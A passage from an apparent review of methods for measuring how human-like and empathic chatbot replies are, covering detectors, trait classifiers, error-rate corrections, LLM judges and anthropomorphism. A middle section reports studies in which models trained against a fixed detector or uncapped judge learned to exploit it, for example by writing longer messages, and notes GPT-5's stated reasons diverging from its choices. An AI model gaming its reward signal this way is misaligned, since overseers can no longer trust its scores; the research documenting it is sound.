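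Zhao and colleagues trained a simple model on 12 features of the text, including length, typos, punctuation and emotion words. Given one human and one machine answer, it told them apart 98.3% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5, so GPT-5's answers were only slightly closer to human ones. GPT-4's answers were recognizable mainly because they were too long, whereas GPT-5's were about as long as people's but had denser punctuation and fewer typos. Many human judges still relied on length, but frequent chatbot users paid more attention to punctuation and typos and were better at identifying the machine's answer.

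The study handled correlated features more carefully than HAL did. It used ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so makes two related features less likely to get large weights with opposite signs.

It also suggests another explanation for HAL's negative weights. GPT-5's stated reasons often didn't match how it decided. For example, its explanations gave greater detail as a sign of a machine, but it tended to choose the more detailed answer as the human one. HAL's statements came from explanations of this kind. Those explanations may have been right that phrasing matters but wrong about the direction, in which case the regression corrected the mistake. Comparing the average ratings of people and models on each statement would show which explanation is right.

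### Training a model to score well

A score for human-likeness can also serve as a training target. Hasan and colleagues had eight models write 12,600 doctor-patient conversations and scored them with the 16 statements. They paired conversations that were about the same patient but had clearly different scores, then trained seven open models to prefer the higher-scoring one. All seven models scored higher after this training.

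Using the weights as a training target is riskier than using them in a detector. In a detector, the negative weight on follow-up questions does no harm if it improves accuracy. In training, it rewards a model for asking fewer follow-up questions, even if people ask more questions than models do. The score also has no ideal level for any quality, so if it rewards brevity, more brevity always raises the score, although some people are brief and others aren't.

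This affected Qwen2.5-14B, the model the researchers examined most closely. After training, its conversations varied less in brevity, follow-up questions, focus on the topic and personal details. They varied more on two other statements, so the loss of variety wasn't general. But the score rates one conversation at a time, so it doesn't reward a model for preserving the differences between people.

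A higher score on the training target is weak evidence of success, so Hasan and colleagues also asked people to compare the models. Sixty-nine participants played a doctor and talked to two chatbots playing the same patient, then said which seemed more human. They chose the trained Qwen model in 61.8% of its comparisons, the original Qwen in 53.6% and GPT-4o-mini in 34.3%.

The benefit of the training is smaller than these percentages suggest, because they include easy wins over GPT-4o-mini. The number of comparisons for each model implies that only 108 of the 326 were between the two versions of Qwen. The researchers also calculated Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict who will win. The difference of 37 points corresponds to the trained version winning about 55% of the time, which could easily be chance with 108 comparisons. The participants seemed to notice features similar to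 those HAL measures. Of the 55 who explained their choices, 22 mentioned brevity and 17 mentioned overly polite or formal replies as a sign of a machine.

Gul and colleagues showed that a model can learn to exploit a detector that stays fixed during training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to play a chatbot user, rewarding it for covering the user's requirements and for naturalness, measured by whether it fooled the detector. Within 75 training steps, it learned to get the full naturalness reward by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. The researchers then retrained the detector every 25 steps on the model's latest conversations, so that such tricks would soon stop working. *DIAL* (2025) used a similar method, with a detector that processed whole conversations and could detect repeated phrases or odd changes of topic.

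The table compares several versions of the model. The pass rate is the share of conversations that at least one of three detectors rated more likely human than not. The last column gives the average probability of being human from the strictest detector, which the researchers trained separately for each model.

| Simulated user | Pass rate | Strictest detector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted only | 10.2% | 0.3% |
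| Llama, rewarded by a fixed detector | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Llama, rewarded by an LLM judge's ratings | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama, no reward for naturalness | 42.0% | 6.6% |
| Llama, rewarded by a retrained detector | 71.8% | 9.4% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on real users' messages only | 68.2% | 25.3% |
| Real users | 100% | 96.4% |

Rewarding the model with a fixed detector or an LLM judge made it less natural than using no naturalness reward. Retraining the detector worked far better, but the model was still less natural after reward training than before it by the strictest detector's measure (last column), at 9.4% compared with 25.3%. Retraining seems to have limited the damage from the other rewards without making the model more human-like overall. A lenient pass rate doesn't show this, and a detector that wasn't used in training is the better test.

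LLM judges have a related weakness, because their scores depend on the written criteria they are given. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a judge rated how much a message resembled a real user's style. Over 998 pairs, real messages averaged 4.07 out of 5 and a model's reconstructions averaged 2.94. But in *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge that rewarded coherent follow-ups and steady progress scored simulated users at 0.851 and real text at 0.772. The researchers warn against concluding that the simulated users were more human. The simulated conversations were longer, and the judge's criteria favoured longer conversations.

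Wang and colleagues guarded against this by capping their reward. Their judge's scale ran from 1 (the real message looks more human) to 7 (the model's message looks more human), but any score above 5 counted as 5. In early experiments without the cap, the model learned to write messages that the judge scored as more human than the real ones.

### What trait scores add

If a detector recognises 90% of a model's replies to people like Ruth, we don't know whether the model is too kind, too cold or only too careful with punctuation. Typos are a strong cue in both HAL and the study by Zhao and colleagues, and *TRACER* (2026) lists a lack of typos and filler words among the reasons why simulated users seem non-human. A model could add a few typos to its reply to Ruth and become harder to detect without treating her any differently. Typos would not affect a valid empathy score, which would show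 whether the reply was warmer or colder than Colin's.

Trait scores can also help to explain a detector's accuracy. A researcher could train a simple classifier on only the empathy, politeness and self-concept scores of human and machine turns, then compare it with a detector that uses the full text. If the classifier were right 60% of the time and the detector 90%, most of what distinguishes the model's turns from human ones would lie outside those traits.

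HAL contains a partial version of this test. One of its original 32 statements, "Shows brief empathy and supportive reactions", wasn't among the 16 with the largest weights. Empathy added little once the regression had accounted for brevity, typos and the other statements. That may be because strangers in a Turing test have few reasons to console each other, or because other statements already captured some of the same warmth. Dropping empathy and 15 other statements lowered HAL's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, so matching people's empathy would probably have done little to help a model pass as human in those games.

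## Whether a trait classifier reads machine text as it reads human text

Comparing the trait scores of people and models only makes sense if the classifier makes the same mistakes, equally often, on both kinds of text. Researchers rarely check this, because they train and test trait classifiers on human writing. Furniturewala and colleagues' F1 scores are for messages that people wrote, so they don't measure how often the classifiers misjudged Llama 3's replies.

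### How unequal errors create a false gap

Two numbers describe a classifier's errors. *Sensitivity*, another name for recall, is the share of empathic turns that it flags. *Specificity* is the share of the other turns that it correctly leaves unflagged. Together with the true rate of empathic turns, they determine the rate a researcher will measure:

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

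In the invented case below, people and a model are equally empathic, but the classifier is more generous to the model.

| | People's turns | Model's turns |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 40% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Correct flags, as a share of all turns | 32% | 38% |
| False alarms, as a share of all turns | 6% | 18% |
| Measured rate | 38% | 56% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

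The researcher would report that the model shows empathy 18 percentage points more often than people do, when there is no difference. The F1 scores would not reveal this mistake, because they are nearly the same for both sources. The classifier misses more empathy in people's turns and raises more false alarms on the model's turns, but F1 combines the two kinds of error into one number.

Classifier errors do much less harm when their rates are the same for machine and human text. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that when two groups share the same error rates, the false-alarm terms cancel and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, a true gap of 20 points would be measured as 14. The classifier would make the model look somewhat more human-like than it is, but it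 wouldn't create or reverse a difference.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to report sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model they compare, and treats a large difference between models as a strong warning sign. But a small difference doesn't rule out a problem. The two values in the table are close, at 0.70 and 0.65. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, which the paper also recommends, would reveal the problem here.

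### Correcting the rates

If the error rates are known, a researcher can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and used in medicine to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It gives 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40 for people's turns and 0.26 / 0.65 = 0.40 for the model's, so the false gap disappears.

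The correction needs separate error rates for human and model text. If the researcher used the human error rates for both, the model's corrected rate would be 0.46 / 0.70, or 66%, and the false gap would grow from 18 points without correction to 26.

So people have to label a sample of human turns and a sample of the model's turns, preferably without knowing which is which. It is easy to label only one of the two. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automatic judge to decide which of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. It estimated the judge's sensitivity (0.87) and specificity (0.97) from 164 pairs, none of which came from two human reviewers. It then applied the same estimates to pairs that did, and calls this "a plausible but untested assumption".

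The hand-labelled turns should also be a random sample of the turns under study. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), error rates from a convenience sample mislead when some items are harder to classify than others. A sample of clear-cut cases, like the top and bottom quarters of the Stanford politeness ratings, would make the classifier look too accurate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) notes that correcting a rate for turns requires a sensitivity measured on turns, so its own sensitivity of about 0.2, measured on patterns of faults, is only a rough illustration.

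Furniturewala and colleagues' empathy classifier was trained on self-reports, which don't exist for a model's turns. To correct the classifier's errors, a researcher would have to measure them against the empathy that readers perceive in both human and machine text.

A small hand-labelled sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen estimator with prediction-powered inference, a newer method that subtracts the classifier's average error in the hand-labelled sample and doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. If the classifier flags 112 of 200 model turns as empathic and people label only 80 as empathic, it overcounts by 16 points, and the method corrects the measured 56% to 40%. A tuned version gives the classifier more weight the more informative it is.

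The table applies their formulas to the invented case. It assumes that people label 200 turns from each source and that the classifier scores an unlimited number.

| Method | 95% margin on the gap between people and model |
|---|---|
| Hand labels only, no classifier | ±9.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.8 points |
| Tuned version | ±7.1 points |

In this case, the classic Rogan–Gladen correction does slightly worse than using the hand labels alone. It uses those labels only to estimate the classifier's error rates and ignores their direct evidence of how common empathy is. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and their simulations show the same result. But even the tuned version of prediction-powered inference would need about 1,100 labels per source to reduce the margin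 of error to 3 points, and many of the differences researchers care about are no bigger than that.

Some recent evaluations of language models use such corrections. *AuAu* (2026), which tests models for authoritarian leanings, applies the Rogan–Gladen formula, under another name, to their open-ended answers. It repeatedly resamples both the hand-labelled data and the answers, so its margins of error include the uncertainty about the error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected figure and shows how to choose the hand-labelled sample to narrow that interval.

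A corrected rate describes a whole set of turns and doesn't show which ones the classifier got wrong, so it can't correct an individual score that compares Colin's turn with the model's. Prediction-powered inference could still correct the average of these scores. People would label both turns in a random sample of pairs, and the researcher would calculate how much higher or lower the classifier-based scores are, on average, than the scores based on people's labels. The researcher would then subtract that difference from the average classifier-based score for all pairs.

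### Likely causes and how to test for them

Length is the most obvious possible cause of a difference in false-alarm rates between human and model text. Suppose a classifier flags a reply if any sentence in it looks empathic, and each sentence has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of a false alarm would be about 10% for Colin's two sentences and about 19% for the model's four. A researcher can test for this by sorting turns that people labelled as not empathic into length bands, then comparing the false-alarm rates for human and model turns within each band. If the rates match within bands but differ overall, length is responsible.

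Researchers can also compare only human and model turns of similar length, but this discards most of the data when the model rarely writes as briefly as people do. Matching turns by length can also remove a real difference, because writing more is one way of showing concern. It's best to report the comparison both with and without matching.

Fixed polite phrases are another likely cause. A classifier may learn that "I'm so sorry to hear that" signals concern, because people who type it usually mean it. A model may use it as a routine opening, as in "I'm so sorry to hear that. Refunds take five working days." One test is to delete the phrase from the model's turns, add it to neutral human turns, then rescore both sets with the classifier and have readers label them again. If the readers' labels hardly change but the classifier's scores change a lot, the classifier is giving the phrase too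 much weight.

To test whether tidy spelling affects the score, the researcher corrects the capitals and typos in the human turns, changes nothing else, and runs the classifier again. "Ugh, sorry. Drinks later?" is no kinder than Colin's original, so any consistent change in score is an error. Adding typos to the model's turns tests for the same error.

The topic or medium may also differ from the training data. Classifiers often lose accuracy on new material, as the politeness classifier did between Wikipedia and Stack Exchange and the empathy models did between datasets. Even when a person and a model reply to the same message, which holds the topic constant, the model's reply may be closer to the training data than the person's, as it was in length for the empathy classifier. A researcher can repeat the hand-labelling in a medium where people also write full sentences, such as email. If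 the error rates for human and model text are closer there, the medium probably caused part of the original difference.

These causes overlap because models' replies tend to be long, tidy and formulaic at once. Researchers can test the causes together by rewriting human texts in a model's style without changing the content.

### What happens to trait predictions after rewriting

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, although their main concern was that AI writing aids make everyone sound alike. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite texts by people whose traits were on record, using instructions such as rephrasing the text or improving its grammar. To check that the rewrites kept the original meaning, they compared embeddings of each original and its rewrite, and 87% of the similarity scores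 were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also rated the similarity of 20 pairs, with an average score of 2.97 out of 3.

For empathy, the researchers used 711 essays about news stories by 57 people from the *Empathic Conversations* dataset. The writers' labels, high or low on each of four scales, came from a trait empathy questionnaire. The researchers trained classifiers on the original essays and then applied them to the rewritten ones. They also prompted a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge the originals without any training.

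| Method | Text | F1 for empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifiers | Original | 0.657 |
| Trained classifiers | Rewritten | 0.603 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 0.436 |
| Chance | | 0.541 |

The trained classifiers were only 0.116 above chance on the original texts, so the drop of 0.054 after rewriting removed almost half of their advantage. Selection may account for some of the drop, because Sourati and colleagues kept only classifiers that beat chance on the original texts, and some of those probably did so by luck.

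The direction of the errors matters more for comparisons between people and models. After the essays were rewritten, the classifiers more often placed writers in the low group for empathic concern, perspective-taking and fantasy (identifying with fictional characters), and in the high group for personal distress. The writers and their questionnaire scores were the same, so the change in style alone produced these shifts. Someone who compared the two sets of essays without knowing this would conclude that less empathetic people wrote the second set.

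The empathy essays scored lower on the trained classifiers after GPT-3.5 rephrased them, though one might expect the opposite given how warm models' replies usually sound. The rephrasing made emotional words more common, but pronouns and conversational words such as "yeah" became rarer. A simple count of emotional words could therefore have scored the rewritten essays as more empathic. A researcher can't safely guess the direction of the error and adjust for it.

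A correction for one trait also cannot be applied to another. Rewriting also made the classifiers more likely to label writers as older, as agreeable and, for speeches from the US Congress, as Democrats. The one exception to the general loss of accuracy was the moral value of care, where F1 rose from 0.619 to 0.648. Classifiers that used embeddings lost less accuracy than those that used word frequencies, which suggests that classifiers less tied to particular words may work better on machine text.

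The study doesn't test conversation directly. The rewriting models are old, the sample has only 57 writers, and a model that polishes a person's essay starts from that person's ideas, whereas a chatbot has to produce its own. The labels also describe lasting traits, but the empathy expressed in a text can change when it is rewritten. A lower empathy score might then be correct, because a text can keep its meaning and still become colder. Researchers who use the method to study expressed empathy should ask readers to rate the warmth of both versions, as well as check that the content is the same.

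### Whether LLM judges solve the problem

Using an LLM judge avoids relying on a classifier trained on the wrong kind of text. The judge doesn't need thousands of labelled news reactions, and it can read Ruth's message before rating the replies. The poor result for Llama 3.1 in the table is weak evidence against this approach, because Llama 3.1 is a small model from 2024 and guessing someone's questionnaire score is harder than rating the sympathy in a message. A macro F1 below chance also doesn't mean that its answers were worse than guesses, since giving everyone the same label scores only 0.33 when two classes are equally common.

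But an LLM judge would create the same false gap if its error rates differed for people and models, because the formula for the measured rate applies to any yes/no judge. The errors would come from the judge's rating tendencies instead of the classifier's training data. Chen and colleagues note that LLM judges tend to give uniform ratings and avoid extreme categories. Such a judge might rate a cold reply and a gushing one too similarly, which would hide real differences between people and models.

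An LLM judge may also rate the same text differently from run to run, unlike a trained classifier with fixed settings. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, propose testing for this by repeating the measurement, as psychologists do with a questionnaire. They had three models process recordings and transcripts of 15 Polish call-centre calls, divided into 552 segments, four times each. The models produced 213 measures, from word counts to estimates of emotion and personality.

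For each measure, the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation:

$$ICC = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

$MS_B$ reflects how much the ratings differ between segments, $MS_W$ reflects how much they differ between runs on the same segment, and $k$ is the number of runs. An ICC of 1 means that every run gave the same ratings, and 0 means that the differences between segments were no larger than the noise between runs would produce.

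Only 31 of the 213 measures reached 0.9, the researchers' threshold for excellent reliability, in all three models. For just 9 of those 31, every pair of models also gave nearly identical values. The table shows some of the results.

| Measure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness strategies, one run | 0.943 | 0.900 | 0.973 |
| Call-centre agent's empathy, one run | 0.366 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
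| Call-centre agent's empathy, average of four runs | 0.698 | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| Agreeableness (personality), one run | 0.993 | 0.891 | 0.999 |

A single empathy rating was therefore too noisy to rely on. Averaging repeated ratings helps, but the standard formula for combining them implies that reaching an ICC of 0.9 would take 8 to 16 runs, depending on the model. The ICCs may be low partly because of the material. If call-centre agents are all trained to be equally courteous, their empathy varies little, and even slight noise will produce a low ICC.

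Random noise mostly cancels out when a researcher compares average empathy over thousands of turns, but it still affects scores for pairs of turns. If the judge gives the same words a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next, an exact copy of Colin's reply will appear to differ from the original.

A stable rating can still be wrong. The models' estimates of agreeableness were among the steadiest results, although a three- or four-minute call gives little evidence of anyone's personality. Krzemińska and colleagues say they tested repeatability, not accuracy, and they used only human speech. Before relying on a judge to compare people with models, a researcher should run the same test on both human and machine text, since the judge might be steadier on one than the other.

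A judge from the same model family as the text it rates might also favour phrasing it would have produced itself, which could benefit only the machine text. The evidence is mixed. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* found no clear bias of this kind in GPT-4o, but in Zhao and colleagues' study GPT-4 usually misidentified its own answers as human.

A judge may rate replies from its own model family higher because they are better, so higher ratings alone don't prove bias. A proper test needs human ratings and at least two judges. In a hypothetical example, people give human turns an average of 3.4 out of 5 and a GPT model's turns 3.6. A GPT judge gives them 3.5 and 4.2, so it overrates the human turns by 0.1 and the model's by 0.6. A Claude judge gives them 3.6 and 3.9, so it overrates them by 0.2 and 0.3. The GPT judge therefore overrates the machine text by 0.5 points more than the human text,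 compared with 0.1 for the Claude judge.

Even this wouldn't show that the shared model family is the reason, since the GPT judge might overrate any chatbot just as much. The researcher would also need turns written by Claude. If the GPT judge overrates those by 0.6 as well, it is biased toward machine style in general, and using it only on other companies' models wouldn't help. Averaging several judges from different families would reduce the effect of each one's bias toward its own family. It would not remove a bias toward long, tidy replies that all the judges share, and detecting that would still require human labels for both sources.

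## Whether the scores match people's judgements and preferences

A classifier's scores may have little to do with how people judge a conversation, even if it makes the same errors on human and machine text. Researchers can check by asking people to rate the same turns and testing whether the scores predict the ratings. Whether people want a chatbot to resemble a person at all is a separate question.

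### Psychological metrics and ratings of quality

Giorgi and colleagues (2023) proposed five psychological metrics for chatbots, none of which needs a reference turn, and tested them against people's ratings.

| Metric | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional entropy | How evenly the words in a text spread over eight emotions | Word list built from tweets with emotion hashtags |
| Emotion matching | How similarly the chatbot's and the user's words rank those emotions | The same word list |
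| Language style matching | How similarly the two use pronouns, articles and other function words | LIWC word lists |
| Agreeableness | A personality trait | Model trained on Facebook posts (correlation with questionnaire scores 0.35) |
| Empathy | The trait of empathic concern | Model trained on the posts of 2,805 Facebook users (correlation 0.26) |

A correlation of 0.26 means the empathy model accounted for about 7% of the variation in people's questionnaire scores, even on the kind of text it was trained on.

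Five members of the lab held 63 conversations, 21 each with ChatGPT, GPT-3 and Meta's BlenderBot, and crowd workers rated how appropriate each turn was. The researchers also used a larger test set combining five existing collections. The table shows adjusted R², the share of variation in the appropriateness ratings that the metrics account for, corrected for the number of metrics. DialogRPT is an existing metric trained on human feedback.

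| Metrics used | 63 new conversations | Larger test set |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional entropy | 0.017 | 0.097 |
| Emotion matching | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Language style matching | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| All three | 0.031 | 0.148 |
| DialogRPT | 0.133 | 0.188 |
| DialogRPT and all three | 0.144 | 0.315 |

The three psychological metrics predicted very little in the new conversations. They did better on the larger set, where together they beat six of the seven standard metrics, though using three metrics gives them an advantage over a single one. Adding them to the standard metrics also improved prediction. On the larger set, the combined figure of 0.315 for DialogRPT and the psychological metrics is close to the sum of their separate figures, 0.188 and 0.148, so they captured largely different information.

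Most of that information came from emotional entropy, which may partly reflect length, because a longer turn has room for more kinds of emotion word. Emotion matching predicted almost nothing on the larger set, although the paper's opening example uses it to separate a good reply from a bad one.

Agreeableness and empathy are traits, so the researchers scored them over whole conversations. The empathy metric accounted for 3% of the variation in overall ratings of the 63 conversations and none of the variation in ratings of another 125. Both samples were too small for a firm conclusion.

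Giorgi and colleagues respond that there is no reason to expect their metrics to correlate with such ratings. This is a fair point, because telling someone what time a shop shuts can be appropriate without being empathic, so a perfect measure of empathy might predict appropriateness badly. But the same argument weakens the evidence in the metrics' favour, because a metric that helps to predict appropriateness measures something relevant to quality that may not be empathy.

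A better test of an empathy metric would compare it with people's ratings of empathy, but the crowd workers weren't asked for these. Without them, the study's finding that ChatGPT "lacks both empathy and personality" while BlenderBot and GPT-3 are high in empathy is hard to interpret. Readers in another 2023 study rated GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions about 1.5 points more empathic than physicians' answers, on a five-point scale. Both findings could be true, since one compares ChatGPT with other chatbots and the other compares a similar model with busy doctors. But ChatGPT's low score comes from a model that could barely predict empathy in the Facebook users it was built for.

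### What sounds human to readers

Cheng and colleagues did ask readers about the quality they wanted to measure, which was human-like tone. Their measure, HumT, uses the language model GPT-2 to estimate how likely a text is to follow "he said" or "she said" rather than "it said":

$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

Here $s$ is the first 300 characters of the text. "Hello!" scores above zero because people say it more often than things do, and computer code would score below zero.

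Four students who knew the project each labelled 600 texts. They labelled only 120 of these for human-like tone (60 model outputs and 60 texts from the web), and the rest for related measures of warmth, status, social distance and gender. Fleiss' kappa for tone was above 0.6, which is good agreement, though a yes/no question about tone is easier to agree on than a five-point politeness scale.

That kappa measures only how well the students agreed with each other. The researchers report that texts the students labelled human-like had significantly higher HumT scores on average, and that scores above zero tended to go with that label. These results show that the scores are related to the students' labels, but not how often HumT gets a text wrong.

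People may also judge human-likeness by things that no text classifier measures. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o and then explained what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether it understood their perspective and 23% how fast it replied. Only 5.5% mentioned empathy, although 78% called the chatbot empathetic when asked directly in a questionnaire. A chatbot could therefore get the same empathy scores as people and still seem like a machine because it replies too quickly.

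Writing style still matters a good deal. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested combinations of name, photo and style for an AI adviser. When the adviser had a human name and photo, a human-like style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.65 points over a machine-like one. An adviser with a human name and photo but machine-like writing was rated no more human-like than one that was machine-like in every respect.

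Users don't generally seem to prefer a more human-like tone. Cheng and colleagues ran HumT on five collections of paired replies in which one reply was marked as preferred. People supplied most of the preferences, but one collection used AI feedback. In all five, the preferred replies had a less human-like tone on average, by about 4% at most. For greetings, however, the preferred replies were 3% more human-like, though that difference could be due to chance.

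The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B to sound less human. People preferred its replies for 40% of the prompts and the original model's for 36%, a difference again too small to show a clear preference. Those who preferred the new version often said it was more to the point, and some disliked an AI claiming to be sorry. Others found the original friendlier. So people may have been choosing useful information over pleasantries rather than rejecting a human tone. Many of the prompts were requests for information or help with code, and Cheng and colleagues note that people favour more empathic language when they want emotional support.

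Text written by people had higher HumT scores than models' answers to the same prompts. Raising models' scores to the human level would therefore move their answers away from the replies people preferred.

### When readers prefer the model's reply

Comparing a model's reply with a human reference turn has a similar problem, because it treats the human reply as the target. If the model's reply is better than the person's, the difference still counts against the model.

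For *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024), a research assistant trained in psychology replied to 15 Reddit posts about parenting, relationships and work, trying to make each poster feel better. Three models replied to the same posts, and 193 people rated all the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which came from a model. In the last column below, the human average is the target.

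| Writer | Average empathy rating | Distance from the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.41 | 0 |
| Mistral | 3.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.09 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 | 4.09 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to show high empathy | 4.14 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to show low empathy | 2.21 | 1.20 |

Mistral is the most human-like model by distance, but readers found its replies less empathic than those of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, so a developer who used distance to measure quality would choose the wrong model.

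These models are old and the human replies came from a single writer, but many other studies have found the same result. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* cites a review in which all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, by about half a standard deviation on average, and another in which 13 of 15 studies did. Length doesn't explain the advantage. In the paper's own first study, readers rated replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 higher than human ones, although GPT-4 Turbo's were only as long as the human replies, at 234 words on average, and the other two models' were much shorter.

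One reason may be that the models rely on a formula people like. The researchers labelled the supportive moves in each reply and looked for common sequences. Between 88% and 92% of the models' replies contained a passage that paraphrased the problem and validated the person's feelings, then gave advice or information, compared with 61% of the human replies. Someone who rates a single reply can't tell that the next one will have the same structure, so people may rate individual replies highly and still not enjoy months of them.

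The advantage also varies with the kind of empathy, which a single empathy score would hide. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found that readers rated models' relationship advice higher for understanding and for the wish to help, but not consistently higher for sharing the other person's feelings.

Most of these ratings are blind, whereas people who use a chatbot usually know that it is an AI. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) describes research finding that people rate AI-written replies higher, but lower their ratings once they learn that an AI wrote or helped write them. Kumar and colleagues also note that people feel less heard when they believe a reply came from an AI. Festor and colleagues found only limited evidence of such a negative effect, so its size probably depends on the setting.

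In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), ten annotators compared human and machine texts in Chinese, Russian and Arabic and preferred the human text about half the time. They tended to prefer human text when they could recognise it and machine text when they couldn't. This may reflect loyalty to human writers, as the researchers suggest, but quality could also explain part of the pattern. The datasets where human text was easiest to recognise included student essays, in which the human writing was also more coherent and sincere. On emotional questions, three of four annotators preferred the machine's answers, partly because some of the human answers, taken from online, were unkind.

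None of these studies compares a model with a friend. Ruth values "Drinks later?" because Colin will be there. A stranger rating the words alone would probably score the model's longer message higher, but that wouldn't mean Ruth would rather have received it.

### Uses that need realism

For some purposes, a model should match people even where people do badly. Medical students need to practise on simulated patients who are sometimes vague or irritable, which is one reason to train models to be human-like, as HAL's creators did. The same goes for the model that played someone in trouble in the 2026 experiment by Kumar and colleagues. If it had been grateful for every reply, participants would have had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A model that is kinder or more patient than a person simulates these roles less well, so the right measure is its distance from human behaviour.

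Developers also use simulated people to test chatbots. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro play a user in conversations with four chatbots, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Crowd workers rated how human-like each side seemed in 290 of the conversations. The simulated user averaged 4.46 out of 5 and the chatbots 3.47. Since Gemini 1.5 Pro appeared on both sides, the instructions to play a person and the role of user evidently made a large difference.

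A high rating is some evidence that the simulated user is realistic, but the raters judged whether it sounded human, and simulated users can sound human while being far more cooperative than real ones. In the chatbots, by contrast, Ibrahim and colleagues treat human-like behaviour as a possible risk.

### Human-like behaviour as a risk

The risk comes from anthropomorphism, or attributing human qualities to things that aren't human. People who think of a chatbot as a person may overestimate its abilities, tell it private information or become emotionally dependent on it. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore count 14 behaviours that could encourage anthropomorphism, including claims to have feelings, a body or a personal history, and attempts to build a relationship through empathy or validation.

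The AnthroBench test starts 960 conversations with messages about friendship, life coaching, careers and everyday planning, and the chatbot writes five replies in each. Three LLM judges label each reply three times for 13 of the 14 behaviours, and a behaviour counts as present if at least two judges find it. The 14th, the use of first-person pronouns, is measured by counting those words.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large had similar profiles. All four used first-person pronouns and validated the user's feelings in more than half of their messages. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test with only one reply per conversation would have missed them. Trait classifiers may likewise give different results for a model's first reply than for a longer conversation.

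To check that the behaviours affect people, the researchers had 1,101 participants talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. On average, participants rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. When describing the chatbot in their own words, those who had used the first version also described it in more human terms.

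This is stronger evidence than a correlation with ratings, because the researchers changed the behaviour and observed the effect. But they changed all the behaviours at once and compared two extremes of a single model, so the experiment can't show which behaviours matter most, or whether users would notice a difference between two chatbots with slightly different scores.

### Whether human-likeness leads to misplaced trust

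Seeming human is harmful mainly if it leads people to trust a chatbot more than they should. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied trust and perceived human-likeness together by having 115 people, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, chat with Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. They varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for one group, and its cognitive and affective (emotional) empathy for the other. Each quality had a minimal, medium and maximal level. The table shows how much ratings changed, on a seven-point scale, from the minimal to the maximal level.

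| Quality | Perceived human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant effect |

Trust depended mostly on the chatbot's competence, which had no significant effect on how human it seemed. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human without making people trust it more, so human-likeness and trust can change separately.

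The effect of warmth is more worrying, because a friendly manner raised trust by 0.60 points even though it doesn't make an answer about biology more accurate. Nearly all of that increase came between the minimal and medium levels of warmth. Kadambi and colleagues also suggest that warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but they found no significant combined effect of the two.

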